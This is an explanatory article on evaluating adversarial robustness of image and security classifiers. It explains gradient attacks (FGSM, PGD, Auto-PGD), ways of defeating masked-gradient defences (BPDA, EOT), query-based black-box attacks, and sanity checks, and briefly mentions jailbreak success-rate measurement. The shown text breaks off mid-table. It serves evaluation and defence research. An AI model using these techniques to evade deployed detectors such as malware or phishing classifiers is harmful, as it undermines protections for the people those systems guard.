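# Measuring adversarial robustness: white-box and black-box attacks, and cross-validation of the results

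## What a robustness number measures

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces such attacks to theoretical work in 1988 and to spam filters in 2004. Research grew rapidly after 2013, when two groups independently found an efficient way to construct misleading inputs for neural networks. Researchers have since fooled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames and road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers.

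To measure robustness, an evaluator attacks the model and counts the inputs it still classifies correctly. The result is usually a single percentage, such as "50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255".

The model in that claim is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one category from a fixed list. CIFAR-10 is a collection of colour photographs in ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel). The classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for each category, then selects the category with the highest score. Its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, determine how it computes the scores.

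Fifty per cent accuracy under attack is a little below average for a model built to resist attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 98 such models that the public leaderboard RobustBench lists for this setting. Their average accuracy is 87.49% on unaltered images and 53.44% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The most robust model reaches 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under AutoAttack.

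### The threat model

An adversarial example is an input altered within stated limits so that the model gets it wrong. NIST's glossary defines it as "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" at deployment time, after training has finished. Tampering with the training data is a different attack, which NIST calls poisoning.

The stated limits come from the threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

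An attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. Someone hiding a virus from a malware detector needs the label "harmless" and has no interest in making harmless programs look malicious. The CIFAR-10 claim uses the broader goal, so any wrong category counts as a failure.

The attacker's capability is the set of changes the threat model permits. For images, this is usually a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change allowed under some measure of distance. The claim uses ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity"), the largest change to any single number in the input. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 numbers at once, each by up to 8 in either direction. Another common measure, ℓ2, is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A third, ℓ0, is the number of positions changed, regardless of the size of each change. *Propose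 with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), for example, uses a budget of 20 changed pixels against robust CIFAR-10 models.

A budget under one distance measure cannot be converted into an equivalent budget under another. RobustBench sets its ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 at 0.5, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Moving every value by 8/255, as the ℓ∞ budget allows, gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, which exceeds the ℓ2 budget. But an attacker with the ℓ2 budget could shift a single value by half its range, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. By Bunzel's count, the 20 models on the ℓ2 list average 76.36% robust accuracy, which should not be read as 23 points better than 53.44% because the budgets differ.

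The 8/255 budget has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same; otherwise the model would be marked wrong for responding to a real difference. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, use thresholds from earlier literature that meet this requirement. As a rough check, *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) gives the ℓ∞ distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to its nearest neighbour in another category as about 0.212, roughly seven times the budget. A real attacker need not respect any such limit. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and Carlini and colleagues think a model that fails this test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones.

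### What the attacker can see

Attackers differ most in what they know about the model. From most access to least, the levels are:

- **Parameters and gradients.** In a white-box attack the attacker, in NIST's words, "operates with full knowledge about the ML system". Knowing the parameters, the attacker can compute gradients, which give for every input number the direction of change that most quickly makes the answer worse.
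- **Output scores.** The attacker submits inputs and reads the model's score for each category. NIST calls these attacks score-based.
- **The output label only.** The attacker learns which category won and nothing else. NIST calls these attacks decision-based.
- **No queries.** The attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and hopes they also fool the target. This is a transfer attack in its strictest form; some versions do query the target in order to train the substitute.

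Everything below the first level counts as black-box, where the attacker has "minimal, and sometimes no knowledge at all" of the system. NIST uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters. Restricting attackers to black-box access protects a model less than the name suggests because, according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

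Most evaluations assume white-box access, even if no real attacker would have it, because of Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows how it works. An attacker with the model's parameters can also do anything an attacker without them can, so, as Carlini and colleagues write, white-box robustness implies black-box robustness but not the reverse. This implication concerns the best attack possible with each kind of access, so a particular white-box attack can still do worse than a particular black-box one.

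### Robust accuracy as a formula

Write f for the classifier, x for an image, y for its correct category and d for the distance measure. Robust accuracy at budget ε is

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\;\min_{x'\,:\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\right]$$

The term 1{f(x′) = y} is 1 when the classifier labels the altered image x′ correctly and 0 otherwise. The minimum is over every permitted alteration, so a single misclassification within the budget makes the whole bracket 0. E is the expected value, the average over all the images the model might be given. In practice, the evaluator averages over a finite set of test images.

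*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that the formula gives ordinary accuracy at ε = 0. An image that the model misclassifies without any perturbation therefore counts as a failure at every budget, so robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy. Carlini and colleagues express the same idea using the maximum loss within the budget, where loss is a graded penalty for error.

The formula defines robust accuracy by whether adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget, regardless of what the attacker knows. The attacker's access to the model affects only how easily they can find those examples.

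The minimum makes the quantity hard to compute. If each colour value can take 17 levels (8 steps down, 8 up, or unchanged), a photograph with 3,072 colour values has up to 17 to the power 3,072 permitted versions, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Random sampling is very unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, which a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching. An efficient shortcut also seems unlikely, because computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for very small networks, meaning that no known method stays feasible in the worst case as networks grow.

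### An upper estimate from attacks, a lower one from proofs

Evaluators bound the true robust accuracy from above and below. An attack gives the upper bound by searching the permitted alterations of each image for one that the model misclassifies. If it finds one, the model is certainly not robust on that image. If it finds none, the evaluator counts the image as robust, although the search may have missed an adversarial example. The share of images counted as robust is therefore at least as high as the true robust accuracy on the full set of images tested.

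*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) proves robustness by computing, for each wrong category, a ceiling on how far its score could rise above the correct category's score anywhere within the budget. If every ceiling is below zero, no adversarial example exists. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the calculation simplifies the network and the ceiling may be too high. Certified robustness is the share of tested inputs that have such a proof and that the model classifies correctly. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) separates the inputs whose label provably cannot change from those whose label is also correct.

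How far certified accuracy falls below true robust accuracy depends heavily on the prover. Maleki and colleagues ran three provers on one network that reads handwritten digits, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The weakest certified 12.31% of inputs, the next 52.31% and the strongest 86.15%, while the network still classified 90% correctly under a standard white-box attack. Its robust accuracy on those inputs therefore lies between 86.15% and 90%, and the 12.31% figure is low because the prover was weak. The strongest prover took about 329 minutes per image, compared with 0.31 minutes for the middle one.

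The two estimates can also disagree about which model is better. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares two CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. One, trained with certification in mind, had 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is known to within a point. The other had 41.99% accuracy under attack, but the prover could not settle any of the first ten images within its time limit of 1,000 seconds, and the paper puts its certified accuracy at about zero. The second network is probably more robust, but the evidence establishes only that its robust accuracy is between roughly 0 and 42%. RobustBench reports only attack results, on the grounds that they are usually much closer to the true value than certified results are, especially for models trained without regard to certification.

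### Attack success rate and average distance

Attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack reaches its goal, and it means little unless the evaluator states the denominator. Suppose a model classifies 87 of 100 images correctly before an attack and 50 afterwards. The attack caused 37 new errors, which is 43% of the images the model had classified correctly, or 37% of all images. An evaluator who counts every final error as a success would report 50%. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the model must have classified the original input correctly for the attack to count as a success.

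The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) covers prompts that get a chatbot to produce what its developer forbids. Evaluators commonly count a request as broken if any one of several tries works. If each try has an independent 1% chance of working, at least one of 90 tries will work about 60% of the time, even though the attack is no better. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues more generally that two success rates often estimate different quantities, which makes ranking them poorly grounded.

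Another summary is the average distance an attacker must move an input before the model misclassifies it, with no fixed budget. This uses more information per input than robust accuracy does, but it can hide how many inputs are vulnerable at a given budget. If every image needs a change of 9/255, the average is 9/255 and robust accuracy at 8/255 is 100%. If half need 2/255 and half need 16/255, the average is the same but robust accuracy is 50%. A weak attack inflates this measure too, because it finds larger changes than necessary.

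### Splits, seeds and folds

A model can memorise its training images, so evaluators test it on images held out of training. CIFAR-10 has a fixed split of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Held-out images matter as much for measuring robustness as for measuring ordinary accuracy, because a model can learn to resist attacks on its training images and still fail against attacks on new ones. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) tracks this gap as robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set.

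Chance affects a robustness number through the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. Training usually begins from random parameters and shuffles the data, so a different seed produces a different model from the same images. Many attacks also begin from a random point within the budget, so a different attack seed may change which adversarial examples the search finds on the same model. Croce and colleagues report how much AutoAttack's result varies between seeds for a few models.

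K-fold cross-validation replaces the single split with several. The evaluator divides the data into K folds and trains K models, each on all the folds but one, then tests each model on the remaining fold. With five folds and all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, each model would be trained on 48,000 images and tested on the other 12,000, and every image would be used for testing once. The result is K robust accuracies, with a mean and a spread. Because the mean comes from K different models, it describes the training method more than any one model that might be deployed.

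### Attack error and sampling error

For a single trained model, the distance between the reported number and the true one splits into two parts:

$$\text{reported}-\text{true}=\underbrace{(\text{reported}-\text{true on the test images})}_{\text{attack error}}+\underbrace{(\text{true on the test images}-\text{true})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

Attack error comes from adversarial examples that the attack missed. It never makes the robustness number too low, provided the evaluator checks that each alteration stays within the budget. Sampling error comes from the particular data and seeds used, and can raise or lower the number depending on how easy the sampled test images are. When evaluating a training method, the choice of training images and the training seed also contribute to sampling error.

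An evaluation often has both sampling error and error from a weak attack. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests on a random quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images and cuts the attack from 100 search steps to 40. The smaller sample has 2,500 images, which gives a typical sampling error of about one percentage point in either direction at 50% robust accuracy. The shorter attack is more likely to miss adversarial examples, which makes the models look more robust than they are. The paper uses identical settings for every model, but the comparison is fair only if the shorter attack misses about as much on each of them.

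Attack error can be much larger than one percentage point. Croce and colleagues re-examined a defence with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced that accuracy to 18.50%, and a simple black-box attack with 30 random restarts reduced it to 7.40%. Strong attacks can also miss adversarial examples. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, which tested two attacks that change only a few pixels, one attack broke 455 CIFAR-10 images that the other had failed to break, and the other broke 263 that the first had failed to break.

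Using more data or averaging over more splits reduces sampling error but not attack error, because an average of overestimates is still an overestimate. If the evaluators had retrained the 52.4% defence on ten different splits and run the same weak attack each time, they would probably have found ten numbers close to 52%, and the agreement would have seemed to confirm the original estimate.

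## White-box attacks: using the model's gradients

The size of the attack error depends on how well the attack searches, and an attacker who has the model's parameters usually searches by gradient. The gradient lists, for each number in the input, the rate at which the loss (the graded penalty for a wrong answer) changes as that number rises. To increase the loss, the attacker raises the numbers with positive entries and lowers those with negative ones. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network, so the attacker doesn't have to test each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values separately.

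### A linear example

Take a model with three input features that answers correctly whenever this score is above zero:

$$s(x)=2x_1-x_2+x_3+b$$

Suppose a model's score is 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + b, where b is a constant, and the score for some input is 0.6. The attacker may change each feature by up to ε. The gradient of the score is the list of weights, (2, −1, 1), so the attacker lowers the first feature, raises the second and lowers the third, each by ε. This reduces the score by 2ε + ε + ε = 4ε, the most that any permitted change can. With ε = 0.1 the score drops to 0.2 and the answer is still right. With ε = 0.2 it drops to −0.2 and the answer flips. The score reaches zero at ε = 0.6/4 = 0.15.

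Guessing the directions works much less well. Only one of the eight ways to move all three features up or down by exactly 0.2 flips the answer. The disadvantage grows with the number of features. If n features all have weights of size m, the aligned change shifts the score by nmε, while changes with random signs mostly cancel and typically shift it by about √n·mε. With 3,072 features, the aligned change shifts the score about 55 times as much. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this kind of argument to explain why changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

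### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The same paper introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which treats any model as if it were linear near the original input x:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attacker computes the gradient of the loss L once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every input number by the full ε in that direction. Ignoring the sizes of the entries makes sense under an ℓ∞ budget, because changing one number doesn't limit how much the others can change. For a linear model that chooses between two categories, FGSM finds the worst possible change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% under FGSM, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network for all ten digits misclassified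 89.4% of the altered images.

Goodfellow and colleagues took this success as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption on networks made of many linear pieces joined together. An image and its FGSM counterpart usually lay on different pieces, and the networks were less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. FGSM can still succeed on such a network, but the gradient at the original image only roughly predicts how the network behaves 8/255 away.

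Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that a network trained against FGSM at large budgets can overfit to the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces, an effect known as label leaking. Such a network does well against FGSM but has no robustness against attacks that take several steps. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise evaluators never to use FGSM as the only attack.

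### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here xᵗ is the altered input after t steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the input to the permitted set. A full run goes as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the original input.
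2. Compute the gradient there and move every number by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project. Under an ℓ∞ budget this means clipping each number separately. If a colour value began at 100, the budget is 8 and a step takes it from 107 to 109, the projection sets it to 108. Under an ℓ2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole change to length ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of iterations.
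5. Restart from new random points, and count the input as broken if any run finds an adversarial example.

(The attack climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the better word. The name comes from treating it as descent on the negative loss.)

The step size α and the number of steps have to suit the budget ε. If α times the number of steps is less than ε, the attack can't reach the edge of the permitted set from the original input. If α is too large, the attack jumps back and forth across the region it should be searching.

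Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for adversarial training, which means training a network on new adversarial examples generated throughout the process. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. At a budget of 8 colour levels, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, 40 steps of PGD from one starting point left 93.2% accuracy, and 100 steps left 91.8%. Using 20 starting points with 40 steps each lowered accuracy further, to 90.4%, and taking 100 steps from each of 20 starting points lowered it to 89.3%.

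Based on such runs, the paper conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much worse inputs than PGD does. Its main evidence was that 100,000 restarts on a single image ended at very similar loss values, with no outliers. The conjecture has held up fairly well for the CIFAR-10 network. In 2020, a much more varied set of attacks brought the public version's accuracy no lower than 44.04%. The conjecture fails badly for some other models, usually because of problems with the loss, the step size or the gradients themselves.

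### Which loss to climb

Most PGD attacks maximise cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers usually minimise in training. It equals −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model assigns to the correct category. Writing z_i for the model's score for category i and p_i for the corresponding probability, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x\big(z_i-z_y\big)$$

The sum is over every category except the correct one. When the model is almost certain of the correct answer, the probabilities of these other categories are all close to zero, so the gradient is tiny. A tiny gradient doesn't hinder PGD, which uses only the signs, but a gradient that the computer rounds to exactly zero does. If the correct category's score is 110 points higher than every other score, each of the other categories has a probability of around 10⁻⁴⁸, which is below the smallest positive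 number in standard 32-bit arithmetic, around 10⁻⁴⁵. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten can produce this rounding without making the model more robust, because it turns a lead of 11 into a lead of 110 and changes none of the model's decisions.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model with this defect. It classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly, and a strong attack that maximized cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only to 79.67%. The same attack with a different loss reduced accuracy to 41.16%. Dividing the model's scores by a constant also made ordinary PGD far more effective.

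Margin losses avoid the problem by working with the scores directly. The best-known one, from Carlini and Wagner, is the highest wrong score minus the correct score, which is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Its size still depends on the scale of the scores, so Croce and Hein divide by another gap between scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores, or "logits", and DLR stands for difference of logits ratio. If the correct category scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 10, to 50, 30 and 10, gives the same loss. The version that reached 41.16% targets one chosen wrong category at a time.

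No loss is best on every model. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, attacked a classifier with an extra "reject" category for suspicious inputs. Cross-entropy reduced its accuracy to 2%, while DLR reduced it only to 20%. On inputs unlike its training data, that classifier gives the classes nearly equal scores, so DLR's denominator is close to zero. Errors this large justify the extra work of trying at least two losses.

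### Automatic step sizes in Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein also object to how PGD searches. Its step size is fixed, even though the best value differs from model to model. It also doesn't adjust its search to the number of steps left or to whether the loss is still rising.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a large step of 2ε and halves it as the run proceeds. The evaluator chooses only the total number of steps. With 100 steps, the algorithm checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found so far, so the run explores the whole permitted set early on and later refines the best candidate. Each move also adds a quarter of the previous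 one as momentum.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 35 with DLR, but the average gains were modest. With cross-entropy, average accuracy was 54.84% under the strongest ordinary version of PGD and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average to 48.53%, so on these models the choice of loss mattered several times more than the step-size control. Auto-PGD's practical advantage is that it needs no tuning, which is why it forms the core of the AutoAttack battery.

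### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is a defect in which a model's gradients mislead attacks even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. PGD also fails on a truly robust model, but because no adversarial examples exist within the budget. Masking increases the attack error without changing the true robust accuracy.

To see this in the linear example, suppose the three features are multiples of 0.1, and a "defence" rounds each one to the nearest 0.1 before the model computes its score. A tiny change to any feature then leaves the score the same, so the gradient is zero and FGSM returns the original input at every budget. The model looks perfectly robust by that test, even though lowering the first and third features by 0.2 and raising the second by 0.2 still takes the score from 0.6 to −0.2.

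In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose design necessarily causes gradient masking. They call the resulting gradients obfuscated and describe three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as with rounding. Stochastic gradients vary between runs because the defence uses randomness. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation. An attacker can often avoid this last kind by rewriting the input in terms of other variables that bypass the chain.

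**Approximating the broken part.** The remedy for shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose the defence first applies a processing step g, such as rounding or image compression, that changes the input only slightly, and then the classifier f. The attacker runs g as usual to compute the output, but treats it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

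$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

In the rounding example, this recovers the gradient (2, −1, 1), and the attack works again. If g changes the input a lot, the attacker replaces it with a smooth function that behaves like g. The attacker should make the substitution only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also replaced g in the forward pass, the attack became many times weaker or failed altogether.

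Thermometer encoding is a defence that turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels). Combined with adversarial training, it had a published accuracy of 80% under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, just under 8/255. BPDA cut this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reached without the encoding. The encoding had made the model less robust, probably because the network trained against an attack that the encoding had weakened.

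**Averaging over randomness.** For stochastic gradients the attacker uses expectation over transformation (EOT). If the defence applies a random transformation t to each input, the attacker follows the average gradient over many draws:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_j(x))$$

For example, suppose a defence randomly adds either +1.5 or −1.5 to each weight of the linear model whenever it runs. The second weight is then 0.5 or −2.5, so a single gradient has the wrong sign half the time. The average of 25 draws has the wrong sign only about once in 2,200 attempts, but it requires 25 gradient computations per step instead of one.

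One defence in the 2018 study randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and said that averaging over many more random choices was computationally impossible. EOT reduced the accuracy to 0.0%.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences, including these two, all from the ICLR 2018 conference and all presented as robust to white-box attack without a formal proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Under the threat model set in each defence's own paper, the new attacks broke six of the seven completely, leaving accuracies of 0% to 9%, and one partially, leaving 55%. The two that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and their published claims stood. The sample is small and old, so these counts don't show how common obfuscated gradients are today.

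### Sanity checks

An evaluator can't observe directly whether an attack has missed something. But some results are impossible, or nearly so, when an attack works properly, and Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues both list checks of this kind. Four of them need nothing beyond the white-box attack. (Others compare it with attacks that use no gradients.)

An iterative attack should break at least as many inputs as a one-step attack. PGD can take the same step as FGSM and then improve on it, so if PGD breaks fewer inputs, it has probably got stuck or has the wrong settings.

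Accuracy should never rise as the budget grows, because every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255.

Doubling the number of attack steps should barely change the measured accuracy. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, accuracy under attack fell by 4.2 percentage points between seven steps and twenty, so seven were too few. Carlini and colleagues expect most white-box attacks at 8/255 to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though they cite one case that needed a million. This check can miss a weak attack. In Croce and Hein's experiments, PGD with a fixed step size often levelled off early at a poor result, and adding steps would not have revealed the problem.

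At large budgets, accuracy should fall to zero, or at least to the level of random guessing. An attacker who can move every colour value by half its range can turn any image into the same flat grey. The model must give all the grey images the same label, so with ten equally common categories it is right about a tenth of the time. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper whose reported accuracy of 70%, at a budget of 0.7 of the range, can't be a true robust accuracy.

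Passing all the checks doesn't show that an evaluation is sound, although failing one is strong evidence that it is faulty. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) tested a defence that adds learned amounts of random noise to a network's weights and that had passed all five of the 2018 checks in its designers' evaluation. On photographs from 100 categories at ε = 4/255, the network's accuracy under PGD was 50.94% without the noise and 60.60% with it, an apparent gain of almost ten points. When PGD used EOT with 25 draws per step, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.50%, about six points lower than without the noise. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checks for any randomised defence, but warn that even this won't catch every case.

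### A 2026 evaluation that fails the checks

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, trained small neural networks to recognise phishing websites from 30 features and malicious network traffic from 42. They attacked the networks with FGSM and PGD at ten budgets from 0 to 0.3, measured in standard deviations of each feature, and averaged the accuracy over that range. For network traffic, the average was 0.733 under PGD and 0.692 under FGSM. The gap was wider for phishing, where the average was 0.756 under PGD and 0.615 under FGSM. At the largest budget, phishing accuracy was about 0.72 under PGD and 0.30 under FGSM.

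The stronger attack therefore did less damage, so the results fail the first check. The paper attributes this to the projection, which it says makes PGD's changes more conservative on standardised features. The settings suggest a simpler cause. The paper describes no random start, and PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.10 from its starting value. At the six budgets above 0.10, PGD could not use the full budget as FGSM did. The projection can't explain the gap there, because PGD never reached the edge of the permitted set.

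If this explanation is right, the PGD curve should fall until ε = 0.10 and then stay flat. The phishing figures closely fit this pattern. A curve that drops evenly from the clean accuracy of 0.91 to 0.72 at ε = 0.10 and then stays level averages 0.752, close to the reported 0.756, whereas an even drop across the whole range would average 0.815. A badly configured attack therefore probably explains the result, without any need to suppose that the classifiers mask their gradients. Rerunning PGD with a step size proportional to the budget would show whether this is right. Until then, 0.30 is the better estimate of phishing accuracy at the largest budget, though the true accuracy may be lower.

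The paper also reports that, after adversarial training, the network-traffic classifier had 0.73 accuracy on unaltered data but averaged 0.78 under FGSM and 0.92 under PGD. True robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy at any budget, so either the attacks turned some wrong answers into right ones or there is an error in the calculation. Label leaking is one possible cause, since the training used FGSM examples. The paper concludes from these numbers that adversarial training made the classifiers substantially more robust, but they can't support that conclusion.

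### Looking inside the attack

The final accuracy doesn't show the path an attack took, and some researchers have looked for signs of trouble there. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step PGD runs on three small networks that classify pictures of clothing. One had ordinary training and two had adversarial training, at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Each step was a quarter of the budget, so 20 steps were more than enough to reach the budget's limit.

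Durgule's conclusion that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness rests on a comparison that mixes two budgets. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves at ε = 0.1, but their robust accuracies at that budget were also similar, at 73.0% and 75.3%. The 60-point difference that Durgule cites (8.4% against 68.2%) appears only at ε = 0.2. The study does support a warning that erratic gradients are not proof of masking. At ε = 0.1, gradient alignment, the degree to which successive gradients point the same way, averaged 0.76 at the first step for one network and 0.20 for the other, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, yet the two were about equally robust. Durgule finds that the number of steps before the first wrong answer separates the networks best, which is unsurprising because the share of images classified correctly at every step is itself a robust accuracy.

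Pintor and colleagues look for failures of the search instead of trying to rank models. They define six indicators that a program can compute automatically:

| What the program detects | Usual remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the software can't compute it | BPDA |
| The loss jumps by 10% or more under tiny random changes to the input | EOT |
| The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that isn't one | Keep the best point found |
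| The loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | More steps or a different step size |
| The attack fools a simplified copy of the model but not the model itself | Attack the full defence |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the budget | Change the loss |

The third row describes a programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

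Pintor and colleagues tested the six indicators on seven defences, using 100 images for each. At least one indicator fired on every original evaluation, and repairing the attacks cut the defences' accuracy from 32–95% to 0–9%. None fired on PGD attacks against an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, which had 0% and 48% accuracy under attack. These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose most of the defences because others had already shown their evaluations to be wrong, so the test provides little evidence about whether the indicators detect unknown kinds of failure. They also acknowledge that a stronger attack may exist even when no indicator fires.

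One of the seven was the defence whose published robust accuracy of 52.4% later proved far too high. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network, which makes the loss extremely jagged. The original style of attack left 67% accuracy on the 100 images. Averaging the gradient over 2,000 nearby points, taking more steps and keeping the best point found reduced this to 9%. Two indicators still fired after these changes, so even 9% is probably too high.

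## Black-box attacks: using queries or a substitute model

An attacker without the model's parameters can't run backpropagation through it, so they need another way to find which changes to an input raise the loss. They can measure how the model's scores respond to small changes, search for the point where its predicted label changes, or attack a substitute model. Evaluators run these attacks even on models whose parameters they have, because an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients can succeed where PGD fails because the gradients are masked.

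### Estimating the gradient from scores

The obvious method is to measure one gradient entry at a time. The attacker raises one input number slightly and queries the model, then lowers it slightly and queries again. The difference between the two results gives that entry. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries and 100 steps of PGD take 614,400. Larger images need more queries. For a classifier that takes colour photographs of 299 × 299 pixels, one gradient takes 536,406.

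Natural evolution strategies (NES) and simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) save queries by changing all the numbers at once, in random directions:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

Each uᵢ is a random direction and σ is a small distance. The attacker queries the model at the input plus σuᵢ and the input minus σuᵢ, multiplies uᵢ by the slope between the two points, and averages the results over n directions. This average replaces the true gradient in PGD. NES draws the entries of each direction from a normal distribution, while SPSA sets each entry to +1 or −1.

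In the linear example, the score 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + b rises by 2 per unit along the direction (1, −1, −1). That direction therefore contributes (2, −2, −2), which has the wrong sign for the third feature. The other three directions that start with 1 contribute (2, 2, 2), (0, 0, 0) and (4, −4, 4). The average of all four is (2, −1, 1), the exact gradient.

With 100 random directions, estimating a CIFAR-10 gradient takes 200 queries instead of 6,144, but the estimate is less accurate. If all 3,072 entries of the true gradient are the same size, the estimate has the right sign for only about 57% of them, and one signed step on a linear model shifts the output about a seventh as far as a white-box step would. The attack still works because it draws new directions at every step, so the errors partly cancel. A hundred such steps take 20,000 queries.

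Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, tested NES on a classifier for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. The attack had to produce one particular wrong category, chosen at random, while changing each colour value by at most 5% of its range. It used only 50 queries per gradient. Two variants of the attack worked with less information:

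| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all categories | 99.2% | 11,550 | $22 |
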